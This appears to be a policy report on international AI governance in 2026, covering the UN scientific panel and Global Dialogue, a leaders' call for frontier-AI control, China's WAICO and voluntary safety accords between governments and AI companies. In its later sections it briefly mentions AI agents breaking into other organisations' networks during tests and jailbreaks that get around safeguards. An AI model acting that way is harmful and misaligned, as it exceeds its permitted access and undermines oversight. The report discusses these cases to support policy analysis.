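China is not a member of the network of AI institutes, but both China and the United States belong to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly has set up two bodies on AI, a panel of scientists and a meeting of governments, and neither can make binding rules. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked for something stronger. By then China had collected 29 signatures for its own organisation.

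| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | The US voted against appointing the experts |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion | Both belong; the US sent working-level officials |
| Leaders' call | At first, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | A proposal for an institution | Neither signed |
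| China's organisation | 29 signatories by July 2026, open to any state | Wider access to AI, if it works as planned | China founded it |

### Forty scientists and 193 governments

The General Assembly created both UN bodies by a resolution in August 2025, following a promise in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

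In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, although the United States objected to the panel, the Associated Press reported. The Basel Committee decides by consensus, so an American objection there could have blocked the appointments. Majority voting worked for the panel because scientists can assess published evidence without the US government's cooperation. Inspectors of American data centres would need that cooperation, so appointing them by majority vote would have achieved much less.

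The panel presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the central problem is that governments need evidence to act on, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that pace, agents could handle tasks three to eight times as large by the next yearly report.

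Shorter briefs can partly make up for this. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), the panel had published one on AI safety and the loss of human control by 21 September, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, invited experts from AI developers and government institutes to contribute to the panel's work. The panel needs those experts because the newest evidence is inside the companies, but it will also have to show that the experts do not steer its conclusions. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues had already argued in Tech Policy Press that the first report did not establish the panel's independence.

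Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. That is a sensible way to keep the trust of governments that disagree, but someone else then has to turn the findings into decisions.

Governments could start doing so at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international forum on AI in which all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and civil society. Its four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

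Before the session, the organisers spent six months gathering more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills or institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments have too little computing power to use AI well, so their ranking is unsurprising. It suggests that a council of all UN members would spend much of its time on access to AI, and that governments seeking stricter oversight would have to offer something in return.

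At the Geneva session, more than 20 countries backed a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Guterres also called for controls on autonomous weapons and for the protection of children, as UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* describes. The session produced little on frontier models beyond speeches. The American representative, Katie Strickland, stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's Roberto Viola wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

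At a closed discussion two weeks later, several participants told Tanner and colleagues that Geneva had gone fairly well, and some saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's mandate runs for three years. Unless the Assembly renews the Dialogue, it may stop meeting while the panel's scientists are still due to report to it.

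Companies have a more prominent place in another new body with UN ties. On 2 July Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is to reach the 2.2 billion people still offline. Some members sell what those people would need, but conflicts of interest are mild with this priority. A council that set safety thresholds for the same companies should not seat them alongside governments in this way.

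### What the leaders asked for

The call of September 2026 began with text messages between heads of government. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of being asked, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were responding to worries that people from AI companies had expressed, Anews reported.

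The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and should make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
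3. UN member states should explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders addressed their first demand, for mandatory testing, to companies. Only a law can make testing mandatory, but the leaders did not promise to pass such laws themselves. Eight of the signatory countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already obliges the most advanced developers to evaluate their models. Canada, Australia and Singapore could pass similar laws without waiting for a new institution. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the appeal had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

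Newspapers disagreed about how many countries had signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21, while DCNews reported 22 in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. At the launch, the Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Her signature did not commit the EU's member states, most of which did not sign, including France, Italy and Poland.

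The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign at the launch either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), but not all of them necessarily oppose the call. At about the same time, France asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security, and in November it launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which companies also signed. Finland supported it, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

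The three tasks of the proposed institution need very different amounts of cooperation. Any group of governments can write a standard. Verification needs the consent of the countries where the developers work, or at least of the developers. Convening states requires somebody to notice that a model has crossed a threshold and be willing to tell the others. At present the company would usually know first, followed by the American or British institute if the company had given it access. If the institution had no testers of its own and its members had no duty to pass on warnings, it could learn that a threshold had been crossed from the news and only then call a meeting.

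### Which table to put it on

Stubb personally prefers an institution like the IAEA within the UN. But he is keeping other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN, according to a Politico interview reported by DCNews. Støre would be happy for the G7 or the G20, which he considers more focused, to take up the idea. Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability". The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, a network of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that Carney once chaired and that is not based on a treaty.

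The IAEA's 35-member board can decide most matters by majority. The G7 and G20 have no inspectors or permanent secretariat, and their members have to agree on every text. A stability board would fall somewhere between these models, much like the Basel Committee.

The G7 has had trouble following up its own work on AI. A framework under which developers report on their safety practices was updated at its digital ministers' meeting in May 2026. A month later the G7 leaders invited AI executives to their summit in Évian, but the texts the leaders adopted did not mention the framework, according to Tanner and colleagues.

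Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20's great advantage over the leaders' call is that the United States and China are both members, though either can block a text. The two might well accept a statement that humans must stay in control, because it would require nothing of them. Disclosure of incidents would be a better test of whether the compact has any substance.

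On 23 November Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the target for most of that year. The May session of the Dialogue is the obvious occasion to negotiate, but in two days 193 governments could only approve a text that a smaller group had already drafted.

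That smaller group exists, at least loosely. Støre and Stubb met online in late October with leaders from 31 countries, and experts from interested governments are now supposed to discuss how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Attending a meeting is a smaller commitment than signing the call, but most successful councils in other fields work through expert working groups, so this one is a more promising sign than the number of signatures.

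### China's organisation

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), along with a 13-point action plan for AI governance. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other international instruments and bodies. WAICO would admit any sovereign state, whatever its values or political system, and its main purpose would be to widen access to AI and help countries that have fallen behind. Western-led bodies such as the G7 process mostly select members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. The UN bodies are open to all states but tie development to human rights. No established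 organisation in the comparison combined open membership like WAICO's with a development-first agenda.

Guey and colleagues summarise each body's priorities in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how strongly the founding text emphasises it. WAICO scores +2, the EU AI Act −2, the network of AI institutes −1, and the UN panel and Dialogue together 0. The subtraction makes scores harder to interpret, because a body that fully emphasised development, openness, rights and safety would score 0, the same as one that emphasised none of them. China's action plan does list safety and controllability among its principles, so the index describes the balance of WAICO's agenda but does not show whether WAICO would ever deal with dangerous models.

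Although most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, they gave the organisation only one point out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership as of June 2026. Nobody had specified who would pay for it or who would make its decisions. The July signing gave WAICO a founding agreement and its first members.

The voting rule will show how much control China intends to keep. Under consensus, China and every other member would have a veto. If votes depended on contributions, China would probably dominate. One vote per country would let the poorer members outvote China, which would be the strongest evidence that WAICO is more than an instrument of Chinese policy. Even then, a founder that pays for the headquarters and supplies much of the technology would have plenty of influence, as Canada's federal government did when it called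 the meetings and set the agenda.

China presents WAICO as an addition to the UN, and China's action plan supports the UN's panel and Dialogue. WAICO and the UN could work together if WAICO trained officials and supplied computing power while the UN continued to do the scientific assessment, but they would compete if WAICO began to issue its own standards.

The United States has also built a group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At its second summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement that favoured growth through AI. Tanner and colleagues list Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU among the new partners, and all four had a signature on the leaders' call three months later. These governments evidently see no contradiction between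 joining America's supply chain and asking for international control of what it produces, though Washington may see one if they start to use the supply chain as leverage.

### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The United States and China have talked about AI before, with modest results. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The same year, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. Each country supported the other's resolution, which was easier because neither text restricted anyone's AI development.

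On 20 September 2026, the day before the leaders published their call, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They also discussed creating a channel for AI concerns, The Jakarta Post reported. The meeting was part of preparations for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that week.

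Trump nevertheless told the UN two days later that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed new structures of global governance the following day, Reporter.gr reported. The US government already asks American developers for early access to their models and has cut off foreign access to some of them, so it accepts government control of frontier AI when it holds that control itself. Its position is therefore compatible with a direct line to Beijing, but not with a world body that could judge an American model.

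A channel would be far less than a council, but it could be useful in an emergency. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American state. A quick message explaining what had happened, in a format both sides had already agreed on, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Both governments would gain from such messages even if they barely trusted each other, so an exchange of warnings is more likely than an agreement to slow down.

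Technical cooperation may also be possible. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating AI models. American officials are unlikely to accept, but universities and institutes in third countries could compare the Chinese methods with those of the institutes' network.

### A council without the two powers

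The governments behind the call control little of the hardware, which limits what they could oversee by themselves. The UN panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves around 10% for everyone else. The absence of the United States therefore matters more than China's. A council could reach most of the hardware if the United States joined without China, but much less if China joined without the United States.

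The signatories are better placed to test models than to control them. Five of them (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union) make up half of the institutes' network. Britain, whose institute is the strongest outside the United States, is not a signatory. The five could still agree on common tests and run them on any publicly available model. However, they would usually be testing after release, and they would not have access to the strongest models that developers keep for internal use.

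The absences would affect incident reporting least. An agent that breaks into an Australian government portal leaves traces in Australia, whatever the company or the US government chooses to disclose. If 31 governments reported such traces to one another in a common format, they could notice that the same agent had been active in several countries. They would still not learn of incidents that stayed inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, which may give the earliest warning.

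Thresholds are the weakest part, because a group without the two powers could not stop a developer from training its next model. The group could still decide what its own members would do when a model reached a threshold, such as keeping it out of hospitals and power grids until they had tested it.

One signatory, the Netherlands, has leverage over AI development because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML relies on optics from Germany. The Netherlands and Germany could in principle make sales depend on how the chips' eventual users behave, but they would be confronting the United States, on which both rely for their defence, shortly after joining its supply-chain group. Withholding machines would also affect computing power only years later. The threat is probably too drastic to be credible over something like a late incident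 report.

Such a council could therefore oversee much of what companies offer its members and what harms them, but oversight of development would still depend on the two governments that did not take part.

### Does it make sense to build early?

Many analysts told the Wall Street Journal that a standard-setter would have little effect without American and Chinese support. The policy analyst Anton Leicht goes further and argues that institutions built before the great powers want them do not last. On this view, a weak council could do harm, because it would take up governments' attention and its failure would discredit the next attempt.

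The history of the IAEA supports this. The agency began work in 1957 because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a way to spread civilian nuclear technology without spreading weapons. Both took part from the start, rather than joining a body that smaller countries had already set up.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a closer comparison. Canada led a group of middle powers that agreed on it in 1997 without the United States, China or Russia. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and for years even some outsiders largely stopped using or exporting the mines. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and five of the treaty's European members decided to leave, including Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all signatories of the AI call. The five had concluded that it was too dangerous to keep a restriction that a hostile neighbour did not accept. So the agreement lasted for more than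 a quarter of a century without the great powers, but it failed where one of them became a direct threat.

AI differs in that most middle powers have no frontier models to give up. This helps them at first, because a council would ask little of them and they would have little reason to leave. But their restraint would also achieve little. If Canada or the United Arab Emirates built a model near the frontier, that country would face the same choice Finland did.

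Part of the case for starting without Washington and Beijing comes from what happened when they did take part. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion piece from early 2026, describes how the world AI summits lost their original subject. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety. Later hosts chose the themes of "action" and "impact", and the New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with a declaration that committed nobody to anything. Waiting for a text that both powers will sign also has a drawback, because the text gets weaker in the meantime.

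Middle powers can also prepare for a time when the great powers change their minds. Finance ministers and central bankers set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 with little authority. When the financial crisis came, the leaders of the G20 could build on an existing body. In 2009 they enlarged the forum, gave it more tasks and renamed it the Financial Stability Board. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States had belonged to the forum from the start. But it shows why it helps to have tested procedures and people who know one another before an emergency, when there is no time to negotiate details such as a reporting form.

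Leicht's argument is therefore strong against a large agency whose inspectors would have nothing to inspect, but much weaker against a group of experts who write common tests, try out an incident form and draft the rules for an emergency meeting. If the powers never join, the members can still use most of this work, for example by making the common test a condition for selling a model in their markets. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, signed the call in that spirit, saying countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more governments.

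### Consensus first, then two thirds

Unanimity would be difficult for a group of 31 governments and harder still for a UN body. Researchers at Oxford have proposed an advisory council for the UN panel that would seek consensus and, if that failed, decide by a two-thirds majority.

The second step affects how governments negotiate in the first. A government that refuses to agree risks getting a text that ignores its wishes, so it has a reason to accept a reasonable compromise while the others still want its support. On a council of 30, an objector would need ten allies to block a decision. If each member independently had an 80% chance of accepting a draft, all 30 would agree about once in 800 attempts. At least 20 would agree 97% of the time, though less often if governments voted in blocs.

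Two thirds is a lower threshold than the 13 of 16 votes that Germany's interior ministers adopted. It would be too low for decisions that impose heavy burdens, but it seems about right for advice. The United States and China could tolerate being outvoted on a recommendation because neither would have to follow it. For the same reason, a recommendation that both opposed might have little effect on frontier development. The other members might therefore keep weakening the text to try to win over at least one of the two. German officials sought near-unanimity in their joint programmes even when the law did not require it.

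A deadline for reaching consensus would help, because otherwise a chair who dislikes voting could put off a vote indefinitely. The deadline might be a few days for a warning about a newly released model and several weeks for a yearly work plan. Members who lost the vote should be able to publish their reasons alongside the decision, so that readers could see whether the objection came from one small state or from the developer's home country.

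The council should also vote only on matters that governments can properly decide, such as which risks the panel should study next or when to call an emergency meeting. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a question of fact. If governments could settle it by a two-thirds majority, a coalition of countries that wanted cheap access to the model might vote that it poses no such danger.

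## The 2026 agreements between governments and AI companies

In late 2026, leading AI developers backed three sets of safety promises, the first made with a president, the second with a group of governments and the third with a king. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three. None of the promises is legally binding, but they differ in how much discretion they give the companies.

### The White House accord

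On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chip designer Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised four layers of control:

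1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

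The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The auditor checks only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, a developer that aimed to catch half of its models' hacking attempts could pass the audit by catching half.

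National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord does not define who counts as independent or how an auditor should test, and does not require any company to publish an audit report. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no supervising agency and no penalty.

The companies set their first dates in early December, after meeting the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. An auditor might start work a month before the standards are in place, and there is no date for the audit itself.

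A broken promise might still have legal consequences. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break public promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, said that wrongdoing would go to the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the same task force, and it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", though easier to prove that it never hired an auditor.

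The task force may give the government a larger role than the accord did. One of its committees is working on a systematic way for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). This could become the American part of an international warning channel. The White House set up the task force for only 120 days, ending in February 2027.

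### The Paris Call

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which draws on a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten companies that signed with them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil-society organisations signed too.

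The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as a supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian government's list.

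ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives a detailed account of who promised what:

- *Developers* will publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts to evaluate them, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight.
- *Governments* will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
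- *Both* will work on a common framework for evaluating models, collect non-sensitive results in a public repository, improve warnings about serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

The promise of whistleblower channels is probably the most useful, because governments can keep it without a company's permission. An employee may know that a developer has ignored a bad test result that an outside evaluator might never see.

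The signatories of the Paris Call set no deadlines or penalties. *Regulación de la IA* (Diario Huarpe) explains that they also gave no international authority the power to order a company to suspend a model. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate" and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. The call also does not settle how much access researchers should have to models. Researchers want deep access, while companies argue that too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data.

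The promise of access adds little for Finland, France and the Netherlands, because the EU's AI Office can already evaluate models under the AI Act. It could matter more to Canada or Norway. But the promise might not hold if the US government made a request like the one that affected the British institute in September.

The evaluation plan relies on the network of AI institutes, which Britain coordinates. Libnanews reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the British institute's expertise at the meeting. Britain may therefore help carry out an agreement it has not signed.

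Some of the signatories also have financial ties. Shortly before the signing, Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that in September, Canada and Germany had promised up to $300 million for the development of safe AI by LawZero, one of the civil-society signatories. A government that owns part of a developer has a reason to want lenient test results, though these ties are not evidence of misconduct. A council would need its members to declare such investments and stay out of decisions about the companies concerned.

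### The Dumfries House Principles

In September King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The foundation published ten principles on 4 December.

LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says that Ditchley drafted the principles with the companies' help, and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none formally signed them. The difference hardly matters, because there is no requirement to report on compliance and no one enforces it.

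Most of the principles are general, such as that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared. A few go further and require that decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, remain with humans, who must do more than sign off on what a machine suggests. The text also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that replicates itself, and attacks on critical systems.

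Drawing those lines is a job for governments, and Burnham hopes to make progress on an agreement through the Manchester Compact. The principles could help him, since a company that has endorsed the idea of red lines will find it awkward to oppose every specific one. Ditchley did not want to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

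### Auditors, results and breaches

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside evaluator? | Each company | Left open, but evaluators must be qualified and independent | No scheme for evaluation |
| Who sees the results? | The company's board committee | The public, except for sensitive results | No duty to report |
| What happens on a breach? | No penalty, though the FTC might act on a false promise | No penalty | No penalty |
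| Who can change the terms? | The companies set the standards, and Congress could replace them with law | No known procedure, but new signatories can join | No known procedure |

The Paris Call comes closest to an intergovernmental council. Several governments signed it. They want a common way of evaluating models and are considering a permanent form of cooperation. But they have no schedule of meetings, secretariat or method for making decisions, and the call will remain a statement unless they create the promised mechanism.

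Under the White House accord, companies regulate themselves while the government observes. The companies develop the standards in their meetings, and no other country takes part. The accord is better organised than the Paris Call in one respect, because its signatories have deadlines and a group of officials who ask about progress.

The public repository is the Paris Call's clearest advantage. If two developers publish results in the same format, outsiders can compare them and ask why one model did worse. Under the accord, a company can announce that it passed its audit without revealing what the auditor tested. But companies could weaken the repository by classifying embarrassing results as sensitive. Someone other than the developer should decide what to leave out, and the AI institutes are the obvious candidates.

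### Why governments want companies to take part

Supporters of company participation mainly cite developers' expertise. National Law Review argues that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could soon be out of date. It therefore sees promise in a law that requires effective controls and independent tests but leaves many technical details to companies and evaluators. The accord's signatories allowed for legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

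Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, made a similar case from experience in finance. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, he pointed out that the SEC and the Federal Reserve had worked out risk models with the industry. The example also supports the other side, given what happened when Basel II let large banks use their own risk models. In September 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the agency's voluntary programme for supervising large investment banks, saying that voluntary regulation does not work.

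Voluntary agreements are also quick to reach. Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in mid-September, and the companies signed the accord about two weeks later. Germany, by contrast, named its AI supervisors almost a year after the EU's deadline. But a short text is quick to sign partly because it leaves out issues that would have taken longer to settle. The accord's signatories needed another two months to agree on dates, and the accord does not include the slowdown Amodei called for.

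The best argument for these agreements is that they can give governments access to unreleased models, which most governments outside the EU cannot currently require developers to provide. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks the laboratories themselves must accept responsibility. The laboratories can act sooner than anyone else when a model misbehaves during training.

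Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said that without regulators to follow up on the Paris Call, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before", Global News reported. He did not object to anything in the call itself.

Companies' expertise and access are good reasons to involve them when governments write a test, but not to let a company choose its auditor or decide what counts as passing. The council of drug regulators separates these roles by having company experts help write its guidelines but letting only regulators adopt them.

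### What companies ask for and what they get

Researchers have more evidence about how AI companies seek influence than about how much influence they have. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers' attention towards particular problems. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned industry influence on academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions, so they cannot establish how often company influence changed policy.

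Counting seats is a more concrete measure, but it measures companies' presence rather than their success. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the 143 members of the European committee drafting technical standards for the AI Act. Companies will often outnumber everyone else on such committees unless somebody pays other experts to attend.

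Companies' written requests can be compared with what happened later. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* summarises comments that Anthropic and Google sent to the US government in March 2025. Google wanted "market-driven" technical standards for frontier models and a federal framework that would override state laws. It also wanted Washington to deter foreign governments from restricting American AI companies. Anthropic said developers should have to test their models for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks.

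The 2026 accord is closer to Google's request, because the companies set the standards and no law requires a test. It opens with the statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This resembles Huang's argument at Dumfries House, where, according to Freedom Bunker, he wanted each company to be responsible and opposed a coordinated pause.

This resemblance does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires that the industry's own efforts helped cause the shift. Trump had his own reason to oppose new regulation, fear of falling behind China, and he kept to that position even though some industry leaders had asked for federal rules. The accord's weakness is therefore at least partly the government's choice. The plans for the task force give more reason to suspect capture. Its mission includes preventing regulatory capture, but officials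 told the Wall Street Journal that it would leave most risk management to the industry, according to ToThemaOnline's *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*. The case for capture would be much stronger if the companies' standards turned out weaker than government testers recommended and the task force accepted them after lobbying.

### Would strict rules shut out rivals?

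The task force's mission reflects a different fear, that leading companies will use safety rules against their competitors. Amodei had asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies could work together on safety. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reported.

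Antitrust law matters here because competitors that agree to slow down or to withhold a product could also be keeping prices up or newcomers out. But some safety work requires them to talk to one another, for example to warn of a new jailbreak. A government could let companies share warnings and test methods while forbidding agreements on prices or release dates. Officials should attend the meetings and publish the minutes, though the accord does not require this.

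Gomez's warning deserves attention, even though Cohere would benefit from lighter rules. An auditor, a safety team and an independent board committee cost Google a tiny share of its revenue but could be a serious expense for a small developer. The accord itself excludes nobody, because only its signatories have made the promises. The risk would arise if Congress turned it into law for every developer.

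A law could avoid most of this harm by applying only to models above a high threshold of capability or computing power, as the EU does with its strictest obligations. Small developers would then be exempt until they built models comparable to the leaders', when the danger would justify the expense. A council could also pay for a shared testing service. Gomez wanted an approach with many kinds of participants, and two months later Cohere signed the Paris Call, so he does not seem to object to common standards as long as his larger rivals don't write them alone.

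### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of these companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. Some may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders cannot verify this, and commitments that cannot be verified do little to reassure other governments.

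At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. METR's count covers publication, which is much easier to verify than whether a company would stop work on a model that exceeded its own risk limit.

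Companies seem more likely to keep a promise when it has a deadline and a result that others can see. The White House accord's promise to hire an auditor has both, so most signatories will probably keep it roughly on time. The Paris Call's repository would be just as visible, but it has no deadline. The Call's signatories could set one for the first results at their next meeting, then publish a list of the developers that had supplied them.

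## What the cases show about deadlock and capture

The seven cases differ in who belongs, how members decide and what happens if they fail to.

| Case | Members | Decision rule | If members fail to agree | Legal force | Role of firms | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ministers' conferences | 16 Länder, often with the federal government as a guest | 13 of 16 votes in several conferences, unanimity in others | Each Land keeps its policy, or federal law steps in | Political only, except for some IT standards | No seat | Parliaments learn late and vote only on laws and treaties |
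| EU AI Act | 27 states on the AI Board | The Board advises, and the Commission decides on frontier models | The Act still applies | Binding, with fines | Answer the regulator and help write technical standards | The European Parliament helped make the law |
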